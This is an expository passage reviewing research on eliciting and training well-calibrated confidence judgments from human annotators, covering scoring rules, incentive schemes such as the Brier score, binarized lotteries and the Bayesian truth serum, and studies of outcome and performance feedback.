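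Many people also found the procedure confusing. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the answers were incomplete or contradictory, for example because the best guess lay outside the person's own range. The third experiment added reminders about the correct order of the values, and the share fell to 11%. Anyone who uses the four steps with crowd annotators will probably have to discard some answers.

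### Half scale, full scale and the meaning of 50%

Annotators judge whether a label is right more often than they estimate a quantity. They can make these judgments in either the half-range or the full-range format.

The choice of scale alone can change the measured overconfidence. In the earlier example of someone who has no idea what the answers are, random errors of up to 20 points produce an average report of 57% on the half scale, or 7 points of overconfidence. On the full scale, the same errors produce reports of 30, 50 and 70%. When an analyst converts these to the half scale, they become 70, 50 and 70%, which average 63%, so the same person looks 13 points overconfident.

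The full scale can reveal a tilt towards "true", like that of Friedman's officials. The half scale hides this tilt because people report confidence in whichever answer they choose, right or wrong.

The full scale also makes 50% ambiguous. Someone who can't read an image and is only guessing should say 50% on the half scale, but on the full scale they should report the base rate, which is 5% if 5% of the cells are blasts. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that many people instead write "50" to mean they don't know, as in the phrase "fifty-fifty". These answers damage calibration, and they lower resolution if they are grouped with cases that really have an even chance. A separate "I can't tell" button would let the analyst distinguish these answers from real estimates of 50%.

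### Rounding and instructions

Rounding does little harm. If someone's true probabilities are evenly spread, rounding them to steps of size *s* raises the Brier score by *s*²/12 on average, which is 0.0008 for steps of 10 points and 0.005 for steps of 25. A calibrated person whose chances of being right are evenly spread between 50 and 100% has a resolution of 0.021, so rounding to steps of 10 points loses about 4% of that, and rounding to steps of 25 loses about a quarter. Most of the loss is in resolution, because rounding groups different probabilities together, while the average report in each group stays about right except at the ends of the scale.

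Rounding can't explain why people are so often wrong when they claim to be certain. If calibrated people rounded every confidence level of 95% or more to 100%, they would still be right at least 95% of the time when they reported 100%. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, men were right 84% of the time when they reported 100%, and women 81%.

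Long instructions made no difference in this experiment. They ran to three pages and compared two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each got 72 of 100 questions right. Paul was right on half of his 50% answers and all of his 100% answers, while Baruch was right on 60% of his 50% answers and 80% of his 100% answers. The experimenter went through both sets of results aloud. Of the 71 participants, including those given short instructions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff considered only six "pretty well calibrated", and all but five were at least somewhat overconfident.

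### Splitting an event into parts

People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

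The same thing could happen with labels. An annotator may think a comment is more likely to be abusive if the form lists threats, slurs and insults separately than if it has a single box for abuse. Making the probabilities add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem, since the category with more boxes can still get too large a share. If listing the types separately raises every reported probability of abuse by a similar amount, it changes calibration but barely affects resolution. Resolution would improve only if the list helped annotators notice abuse in the comments that contain it.

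### Words instead of percentages

Many professionals express confidence in words such as "likely" or "possible". Friedman's survey showed that using the intelligence vocabulary doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Verbal judgments are also harder to score because the words have no fixed numerical value.

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) examines the phrases radiologists use in their reports to express certainty. The researchers treated each phrase as a distribution of probabilities rather than a single number, since "likely" can mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. They then compared these distributions with how often the condition was present. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Using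 one conversion table for all conditions would therefore correct some reports and make others worse. The researchers instead suggest, for each condition, which phrases a radiologist should use more or less often.

Words can also reduce resolution when people use them differently. Suppose one annotator says "likely" for a 60% chance and another for an 85% chance, equally often. An analyst who pools their answers will find that "likely" means 72.5%. That figure is calibrated, but using it for both annotators loses the difference between them and raises the Brier score by 0.016, about nineteen times as much as rounding percentages to the nearest ten. The analyst can recover the difference by converting each annotator's phrases separately, but this requires enough gold items per person to estimate what each one means by "likely".

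## Paying people to report what they believe

Paying annotators five cents for each correct label gives them a reason to pick the most likely label, but no reason to think about the confidence they report with it, because they earn the same whether they report 60% or 100%. If the project manager also prefers to rehire people who sound sure, annotators have a reason to report 100% every time.

Tying pay to the confidence report can still reward annotators for overstating their confidence. Suppose an annotator who reports 70% earns 7 cents if the label is right and 3 cents if it is wrong, one who reports 80% earns 8 or 2 cents, and so on up to 10 or 0 cents for reporting 100%. Someone who believes a label has a 70% chance of being right then expects 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 cents from reporting 70%, but 0.7 × 10 = 7 cents from reporting 100%. Anyone who thinks a label is more likely right than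 wrong maximizes their expected pay by reporting 100%.

### Why the Brier score makes honesty pay

The Brier score doesn't have this fault. Let q be the probability that a person believes and r the one they report. Their loss is (1 − r)² if the label is right and r² if it is wrong, so they expect a loss of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q − 2qr + r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The term q(1 − q) stays the same whatever the annotator reports. The term (r − q)² is zero if the annotator reports exactly what they believe and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the smallest expected loss. The manager can then pay, for example, 10 cents times (1 − loss) for each gold item, and needs to know the answers only to those items. As long as annotators can't tell which items are gold, they maximize their expected pay by reporting honestly on every item, though the incentive per item shrinks as the share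 of gold items falls.

The incentive to report accurately is weak when a report is already close to what the annotator believes. Someone who believes 70% and reports 90% raises their expected loss from 0.21 to 0.25, a difference worth 0.4 cents. A report that is five points off costs 0.025 cents, or 25 cents over a thousand gold items, and many annotators would reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort. They gain more by looking at the image more carefully. If a closer look raises their chance of being right from 70% to 90%, their expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.09, which is worth 1.2 cents.

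The logarithmic score is also proper. Its loss is −ln(r) if the label is right and −ln(1 − r) if it is wrong, and setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero again gives r = q. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ mainly near 0 and 100%. The table shows how much a false report adds to the expected loss, as a share of the loss from always reporting 50%.

| Belief | Report | Added loss, Brier | Added loss, logarithmic |
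|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| 70% | 90% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 99% | 3% | 21% |

A manager who worries mostly about false certainty may therefore prefer the logarithmic score. However, its loss for a wrong answer at 100% is infinite, so the manager has to limit reports to a range such as 1 to 99%. The logarithmic score is also no better at separating 70% from 75%, because under any smooth scoring rule that makes honesty optimal, the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report.

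### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

The derivation assumes that people want the highest expected payment. Many people would accept less on average to reduce their risk. Suppose the manager pays a dollar times (1 − loss). A report of 80% then earns 96 cents if the label is right and 36 cents if it is wrong, while a report of 50% earns 75 cents either way. Someone who believes 80% expects 84 cents from an honest report, but may prefer the certain 75 cents. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, their best report is about 74%.

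Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize:

1. The person reports a probability.
2. The experimenter finds out what happened and calculates the squared error, as in the Brier score.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The person wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

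The chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error. Since only two payments are possible, a cautious person can't trade a high payment for a safer middling one. If they value winning at u(win) and losing at u(lose), and win with probability p, their expected utility is u(lose) + p · (u(win) − u(lose)). This rises with p however they feel about risk, so they again do best by reporting their belief, which makes p as large as possible.

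*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, a 2009 working paper, compared lottery payments with direct Brier payments among 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many balls of each colour an urn contained and reported the probability of drawing a certain colour. Their root-mean-square error was about 10 points with lottery payments and 13 with direct payments. With direct payments, more risk-averse students also gave reports closer to 50%. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout likewise found evidence that lottery payments remove the effect of risk attitudes.

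The lottery can't help when someone has a hidden stake in the answer. If annotators get extra work whenever they flag a cell for a second look, they have a reason to understate their confidence. No bonus formula can reliably cancel that incentive, because the manager doesn't know how much the extra work is worth to them.

### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether people respond to the lottery as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh first learned the chance that it would choose red, such as eight in ten. For a chance to win $8, they then reported the probability that it had chosen red, which was the same number they had just read.

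All the students knew that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned.

| Further information about the payment | Reports that differed from the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| How the draw worked, without figures | 24.5% |
| Exact chances of winning, and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% |

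The students who saw the exact chances mostly erred towards 50%. Another group started without figures but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. As they learned how the payment worked, their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

This happens because a report closer to 50% can look like a good trade to students who forget that one urn is likelier. If a student who knows that red has an 80% chance reports 70%, the chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls, but only from 84% to 83%. Some students saw a more cautious report as insurance. One wrote that staying at 50–50 gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. The students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who moved their reports toward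 50%.

To check that the payment was the cause, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without asking for any probability. Most didn't choose the pair that gave them the best overall chance, and they again leaned towards pairs in which the two chances were similar. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards 50%, but it reuses the original data, so it can't show whether other people behave the same way.

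This doesn't contradict the Hokkaido experiment, which showed only that lotteries worked better than direct payments. Danz and colleagues found that explaining direct Brier payments also made reports worse.

The distortion can hide real differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people do sums, compete in groups of four, and estimate their chance of coming first. When participants weren't given figures on the payment, men put their chance 15 points higher than women who performed equally well. When they were given figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A manager who pays annotators this way could wrongly conclude that they are all about equally confident.

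The practical answer may be to tell annotators, truthfully, that they earn most on average by reporting what they believe, and to offer the formula to anyone who wants it. Only one of the 60 students given such an offer accepted it. But annotators who haven't seen the formula are responding to a promise rather than to the incentive itself. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared these payment methods with unpaid reports online, and their results suggest that the theoretically better methods don't always produce better data.

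### Contests reward exaggeration

Managers often prefer to give prizes to the best few annotators, as in the labelling contests on the app DiagnosUs. Even if a contest ranks annotators by a proper score, it can ruin their incentive to report what they believe, because they try to beat everyone else's score rather than get a good score on average.

A prize for the best Brier score can give people a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose Ann and Ben compete for one, and both believe that a label has a 70% chance of being right. If both report 70%, they tie and each has a 50% chance of winning. If Ann reports 100% instead, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but she beats Ben whenever the label is right, so her chance of winning rises to 70%. Ben has the same reason to exaggerate. Once both report 100%, neither can gain by going back to 70%, because that would lower their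 chance of winning from 50% to 30%.

This effect weakens with more items when two people compete, but it strengthens with more contestants. Suppose a hundred annotators judge the same twenty labels and correctly believe that each label has an independent 70% chance of being right. If they all report 70%, each wins 1% of the time. If one of them instead reports 90% for every label, she wins whenever at least 17 labels are right, which happens about 11% of the time.

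The manager can keep a single prize and restore honesty by drawing lots. With two people, Ann's chance of winning could be

½ + ½ × (Ben's loss − Ann's loss)

Ann can't affect Ben's loss, so she does best by minimising her own expected loss. If Ben is honest, claiming 100% now lowers her chance from 50% to 45.5%.

### Double or nothing

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment scheme that lets crowd workers skip questions they aren't sure of instead of reporting their confidence as an exact percentage. In one example, the bonus starts at 10 cents and the task contains three gold items. The bonus doubles for each gold item the worker answers correctly, stays the same for each one they skip, and falls to zero if they get any wrong. The maximum bonus is 80 cents.

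If a worker has confidence p in an answer, submitting it multiplies their expected bonus by 2p. This is more than 1 only if p is above 50%, so they should skip questions where they are less confident than that. A manager who wants a threshold of T multiplies the bonus by 1/T for each correct answer instead of doubling it. On questions with two options, T has to be above 50%, since nobody should be less than 50% confident in the option they prefer.

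The method extends to several levels of confidence. Suppose "absolutely sure" multiplies the bonus by 5/3 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, while "moderately sure" multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5. These are the expected multipliers, with the best choice in bold:

| Worker's confidence | Skip | Moderately sure | Absolutely sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | **1.00** | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 1.00 | **1.10** | 1.00 |
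| 90% | 1.00 | 1.40 | **1.50** |

The boundaries in this example are 50 and 75%.

Shah and Zhou prove that no penalty milder than losing everything for one mistake is possible under a condition that sounds almost trivial: someone who answers some gold items and gets all of those wrong should receive the minimum payment. In the version with skipping, only the multiplicative rule meets this condition and also gives workers the right incentive to skip. The rule also pays little to people who click at random. With three two-option gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, they would earn 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents if the manager paid separately for each correct answer.

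Shah and Zhou tested their payments on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed payment per correct answer, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could also state a level of confidence. The workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, at a similar or lower total cost. Majority votes among 3 to 11 workers were also more accurate in most cases, often with half as many errors or fewer.

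The ordinary form had no skip button, however, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from letting people skip. Shah and Zhou doubted that moderate changes in the amounts would have made much difference in such short tasks. The rule also assumes that workers maximise their expected bonus, but risk-averse workers will skip questions they should answer, since one mistake can cost them the whole bonus.

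### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Sometimes there are no gold items, for instance when annotators judge whether a joke is offensive. The simplest solution is to pay two people when their answers match, but this rewards guessing what the other will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment methods and gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture. That person is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

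Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, instead uses each person's answer to forecast another person's answer. Suppose an annotator who finds a comment abusive thinks there is a 70% chance that the next annotator will call it abusive, and one who doesn't thinks the chance is 20%. The manager turns the label "abusive" into a forecast of 70% and "not abusive" into a forecast of 20%, then scores the forecast against the next annotator's label with the Brier score. An annotator who finds the comment abusive expects a loss of 0.21 if she says so and 0.46 if she doesn't, so she does best by answering honestly, as long as everyone else is honest too.

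The manager has to know all these percentages, and the annotators have to believe the same ones. Annotators can also earn more by colluding than by answering honestly. If they all answer "not abusive" to everything, every forecast gives a 20% chance of "abusive", nobody says it, and the loss is always 0.04, compared with an average of 0.18 for honest annotators.

Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people on Mechanical Turk repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more than honest ones, while people who received a fixed payment were more truthful. However, the game made collusion easy and honest answers took no effort, and both conditions favoured the fixed payment.

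#### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the manager to know the percentages. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. They earn more if their prediction is accurate and if more people gave their answer than the group predicted. *Creating Truth Telling* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) calls such an answer "surprisingly common".

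It works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do. In the example, an annotator who finds a comment abusive expects 70% of the others to agree. She thinks those who agree will predict that 70% choose "abusive" and the rest will predict 20%, which averages 55%. She therefore expects "abusive" to be more common than the group predicts. Someone who finds the comment harmless expects 80% to share that view and the average prediction to be 70%, so honesty is the best choice for both.

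The theory requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and answer honestly, but Lehmann notes that real respondents' assumptions often differ widely. The method also works only when respondents choose from a fixed set of answers, so it can reward an honest label but can't directly reward an honest confidence report such as "83%".

Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. People under the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of them, even when they earned a little for every name they claimed. In another experiment, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. Under the truth serum, people asked the hypothetical question said they would donate 47%.

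These results may have little to do with the formula. In most such experiments, the researchers didn't explain it and just told people that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and points out that the promise isn't always true, because which answers earn the most depends on how others answer. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid more for some results than for others. Telling people that an algorithm could detect truth-telling made them more honest, but showing them their scores added little. The top third also received a bonus, so people were competing for money. The best evidence for the formula is an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec made no such promise. People were just shown their scores after each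 answer, and they became more accurate as the survey went on.

#### Scoring probabilities against other people's probabilities

For confidence reports, a more direct substitute for the truth is a group's average or median probability. But someone who believes 90% and expects the group to average 70% does best by reporting 70%, so scoring against the group works well only if people think the group knows better than they do.

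Karger and colleagues created that situation with 1,284 people on Prolific, who made forecasts under one of three payment schemes. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for being close to the actual outcomes, and some earned more for being close to the predictions of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. Those paid to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with a fixed payment, and about as accurate as those paid by the outcomes. A manager who has no known answers to score against might similarly score annotators against a panel of doctors. The experiment doesn't show that scoring annotators against each other would work as well.

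### Honest reports of mistaken beliefs

Payment can also improve beliefs by making people work harder. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that Lehmann describes, people guessed which of two boxes was right and could do an extra task to see a marble from the right box. They did this most often when they earned money for a correct guess, less often when the money depended on other people's guesses, and least often for a fixed payment. Those who saw more marbles guessed better.

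But people can't learn from a payment rule how far to trust what they have seen. Shah and Zhou assume that workers know their own chance of being right, and admit that this is an idealisation. Suppose an annotator sincerely believes that each label has a 90% chance of being right, when the true figure is 70%. She would calculate an expected loss of 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.13 for reporting 70%. Under a proper scoring rule, she therefore has a reason to keep reporting 90%, although 70% would earn her more. Raising the stakes doesn't change this, and the football fans in the study by Simmons and Massey still favoured their own team when $50 depended on it.

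If each gold item pays 10 cents times (1 − loss), this annotator expects to earn 9.1 cents per item but earns 7.5 on average. The payment removes any motive to report something other than 90%, but she can find out that 90% is wrong only by seeing her results.

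## Learning from feedback

Outcome feedback gives annotators the right answer after each judgment. Performance feedback summarizes how well their confidence has matched their accuracy over many judgments, for example with a calibration curve. A trainer can also teach them about the subject itself, such as how a blast differs from a normal cell. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) calls this "environmental feedback", although it needn't refer to anything the learner has done.

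Performance feedback has the best record of reducing overconfidence, but often only because people lower their confidence in everything. Teaching improves resolution but can make overconfidence worse. Outcome feedback is the easiest kind to give, but researchers disagree about whether it improves calibration.

### Why one outcome teaches so little

Suppose an annotator reports 80% for every label and wants to know whether she is calibrated or is really right only 65% of the time. One label in five should be wrong anyway, so a single mistake is only weak evidence of overconfidence:

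- A wrong label is 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75 times as likely if she is right 65% of the time as if she is right 80% of the time.
- A right label is 0.65 / 0.80 = 0.8125 times as likely.

She can combine the evidence by multiplying these figures. After six right labels and four wrong ones, she gets 0.8125⁶ × 1.75⁴ ≈ 2.7. If she initially considered both possibilities equally likely, the odds are only 2.7 to 1 that she is overconfident. If she really is right 65% of the time, she will typically need about fifty labels before the odds reach 20 to 1.

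Without performance feedback, an annotator who uses several confidence levels also has to remember the confidence she reported for each item and compare it with the correct answer herself.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel cite evidence that outcome feedback can also add to overconfidence through hindsight bias, the mistaken feeling of having known the answer all along.

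Practice without feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, describe an experiment by Paese and Sniezek in which this happened to people judging how professional baseball players would perform.

### The 1980 training experiments

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested performance feedback more intensively than almost anyone since. Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in the half-range format in each of 11 sessions. After each session they received their own calibration curve, Brier score and average overconfidence, and discussed the results with a trainer for five to ten minutes. They never saw the correct answers, so whatever they learned came from the summaries.

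Participants' calibration clearly improved, and almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback summary. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then tried a course of three sessions and found the same pattern. Resolution didn't improve.

The training carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgment and not at all to two others. About a third of the people trained had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff couldn't explain why these people seemed to need no help. The two experiments trained only 24 people, and Pulford and Colman object that 12 of them were acquaintances of the experimenters.

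Some of the benefit may last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also gave the study's 500 questions to 15 people they had trained three to twelve months earlier. The trainees' calibration error was 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group. The trainees said they were 100% confident in 10% of their answers, and 96% of those were right. The untrained group said so for 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were right.

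This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The untrained people had answered a job advertisement, the trainees were those who agreed to come back, and the researchers asked only the trainees to be as well calibrated as possible.

The trainees were no better than the untrained group at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. For every ten-point rise in accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones, the trainees' confidence rose by about three points and the untrained group's by nearly four. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trainees' average confidence would match their accuracy on a test where they got 63% right, and the untrained group's on a test where they got 78% right. Both groups got 67 or 68% right on this test, about what the trainees had scored at the end of their training. So the trainees may simply have been lucky that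 the test's difficulty suited their new, lower level of confidence.

In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein similarly suspected that people learned from the few methods that had reduced overconfidence which way to move their confidence ratings, without gaining a better sense of what they knew.

### Feedback against teaching

Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with teaching. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 psychology students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as medieval and Renaissance. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy, based on an earlier group's answers.

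The experimenters then randomly assigned the students to three groups. They gave each of the 29 students in the feedback group a calibration curve of their own answers and spent two to five minutes explaining it, stressing the need to avoid extreme probabilities. These students could look at their curve and notes during the next test. Another 30 students attended a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

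| Group and slides | Overconfidence in points, before → after | Resolution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Lecture, hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Neither, hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Feedback, easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Lecture, easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither, easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Feedback reduced only overconfidence, and the lecture improved only resolution. Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and resolution are separate skills and that a training programme needs both kinds of instruction.

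The lecture made students more overconfident on easy slides because their average confidence rose from about 78% to 92%, while their accuracy rose only from 74% to 81%. In the handwriting experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, by contrast, studying labelled samples improved both accuracy and calibration. Stone and Opel suggest that their lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students expected to get nearly everything right. People who had to work out their own rules from handwriting samples may have trusted those rules less. Annotation guidelines often consist of firm rules too, so annotators who have just read them may overestimate how much they have learned.

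Performance feedback helped modestly. On hard slides, overconfidence fell only just significantly more with feedback than without training (p = 0.05), and on easy slides the difference wasn't significant. Murphy's calibration error on hard slides fell from 0.095 to 0.067 with feedback and hardly changed without training, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.07). Only the lecture improved the Brier score for hard slides significantly more than no training did.

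Students who got feedback mainly learned to give extreme answers less often. The other two groups reported 0% and 100% more than any other values, while the feedback group rarely used them and mostly stayed between 30 and 70%, as the experimenters had advised. However, the feedback group's calibration curve for the hard slides was only slightly closer to the diagonal than the other groups' curves, and when these students did claim certainty, they weren't much more reliable.

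### Can feedback improve resolution?

Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), in *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, tested people on general knowledge over four weeks. Some got a detailed statistical breakdown of their performance on the previous week's test, and others got no feedback. The feedback improved resolution but didn't improve calibration or reduce overconfidence.

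Stone and Opel think this improvement may be an artefact. Participants had to come up with their own answers, and the analysis left out the questions they skipped, more than a third of the total, which left few answers per person. If feedback made participants feel judged, they may have used more of the confidence scale, which raises measured resolution even when people are no better at telling which answers are right.

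The size of the artefact is easy to calculate. Take someone whose confidence has nothing to do with their accuracy. If they give N answers spread over K confidence levels and get a share q̄ right, their measured resolution will on average be

q̄ · (1 − q̄) · (K − 1) / (N − 1)

With 40 answers and 60% right, this is 0.012 for three confidence levels and 0.043 for eight. The increase is about as large as the one the art lecture produced on hard slides, although this person has learned nothing. Stone and Opel don't show that Sharp's participants used more levels after feedback, so a real improvement is still possible.

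In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. The forecasts were about football games, according to Stone and Opel. Feedback about calibration improved calibration but had no effect on resolution. Another group received feedback about resolution and didn't improve on any measure. Forecasters may learn from a low resolution score that they can't tell safe predictions from risky ones, but they don't learn what to look for.

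Benson and Önkal's forecasters also improved in a single step, but only after their second round of feedback, between the second and third sessions. By then they had made 110 forecasts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had answered 200 questions before their first feedback, so the two results may be consistent on roughly how many judgments a useful summary requires.

Bornstein and Zickafoose found that telling people about their overconfidence made them less confident but didn't improve their calibration or resolution. Someone who says 90% too often and 60% too rarely can lower every report by the same amount and still be miscalibrated at most confidence levels.

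### Feedback without a trainer

A five-minute personal discussion with each of a thousand annotators would take 83 hours. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments in which a computer gave people individual feedback instead. Participants predicted the results of baseball games in one experiment and, in the other, whether players in a modified form of blackjack would "bust" (exceed the permitted card total).

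The automated feedback lowered people's confidence compared with a control group. In the blackjack experiment, this reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The more realistic baseball experiment showed no clear benefit. So a trainer isn't always necessary, but the evidence for better calibration comes from a controlled game of blackjack.

A program can also score people after every answer. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed scoring rules for this purpose and used tests with users to decide what properties they should have. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested one such rule, a version of the logarithmic score meant to be easier to understand.

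In two experiments with 610 and 871 people, participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned whether they were right after each answer and what share they had got right after each block of questions. A second group also learned their score after each answer and their overall over- or underconfidence after each block. A control group received no feedback. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to consider evidence against their own views, were better calibrated, but they didn't improve more than others.

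A score for a single answer has much the same weakness as a single outcome. Under the Brier score, for example, an annotator who reports 80% loses 0.04 points when she is right and 0.64 when she is wrong. If she is right 65% of the time, she loses 0.25 on average, and reporting 65% would reduce this to 0.2275. She is supposed to notice this improvement of about 0.02 points per answer, but each score varies by 0.60 depending on whether she happens to be right. She also never sees what she would have scored by reporting 65%.

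But the second group also learned how over- or underconfident they were overall, and this didn't help either. Martin and Mandel had far more participants than the earlier experiments, so their result is harder to attribute to chance. The feedback may have failed because it lacked the calibration curve and conversation included in the successful training by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel. People can't tell from a single overconfidence figure which of their reports are too high, and nobody checks that they have understood it.

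Another possible reason is that the participants had little overconfidence to remove. Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts similar questions about urban populations, and the analysts were underconfident before any training. If Martin and Mandel's participants were also close to calibrated at the start, feedback could hardly have improved their average.

### The dispute over outcome feedback

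In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman and colleagues call outcome feedback ineffective for teaching calibration. Two years earlier, Kelly and Mandel cited four studies in which it helped and one in which it didn't. In one of the four, by Du and colleagues, adding performance feedback to outcome feedback brought no further improvement.

Hegeman's team rely on Martin and Mandel and on an older study of perception, *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994). In that study, people made visual judgments, such as which of two lines was further from a central mark. On difficult tasks, showing people after each judgment whether they were right had no effect on calibration, but it improved resolution.

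Petrusic and Baranski then found a different pattern with the same kind of task in *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (1997). They mixed hard and easy judgments in different proportions. Feedback after each judgment improved calibration when the task as a whole was hard and worsened it when the task as a whole was easy.

The experiment by Hegeman and colleagues can't show whether outcome feedback improves calibration, because it had no comparison group without feedback. All 300 novices learned the right answer after each of their first 100 cells. They remained badly over-extreme during this phase, which suggests that feedback didn't quickly correct the problem, but they might have been even worse without it.

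Stone and Opel's explanation for the conflicting results is that learning outcomes helps when it gives people an accurate impression of how well they are doing overall. In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Half then learned the right answers. On the next thirty questions, that half was slightly underconfident, while the rest were overconfident.

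Five outcomes can be enough to show overconfidence if the results are much worse than expected. A calibrated person who is 90% sure of each of five answers will get four or more wrong only about once in 2,000 tests. A large surprise can also lead people to overcorrect, as it did here. Pulford and Colman add that bad results have less effect on people who already know they are doing badly.

Learning outcomes can also make people's confidence less accurate. Stankov and Crawford found that people became more overconfident when they learned the answers during a vocabulary test. Stone and Opel presume that these people thought they were doing better than they were. Similarly, an annotator who sees that they got a long run of easy items right may become too confident about the hard ones.

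Pulford and Colman tested whether the difficulty of the questions determines the effect of outcome feedback. They gave each of 150 students twenty *Trivial Pursuit* questions that were all hard, all medium or all easy, and told half of the students the right answer after each question. They expected the feedback to help because each question was a good guide to the difficulty of the next. In a mixed set, a mistake on one question is little help in judging how sure to be of another.

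The feedback had no significant effect. Students were 7.5 points overconfident on hard questions and 11.4 points underconfident on easy ones. On the hard questions, they became better calibrated towards the end whether or not they heard the answers, perhaps because they noticed for themselves how little they knew.

Twenty questions may have been too few. If a student's true accuracy is 79%, chance typically moves their score on twenty questions by about nine points in either direction, almost as much as the bias they were supposed to discover. Benson and Önkal gave people more practice, with outcomes for 55 forecasts at a time, and still found very little effect.

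The clearest recent success, on a different kind of task, is Niu and Harvey's (2022) *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, in which people predicted inflation and were then told the actual figure. The feedback lowered their forecasts and reduced their overconfidence. These improvements lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned from it and weren't just trying harder because they expected to see their results.

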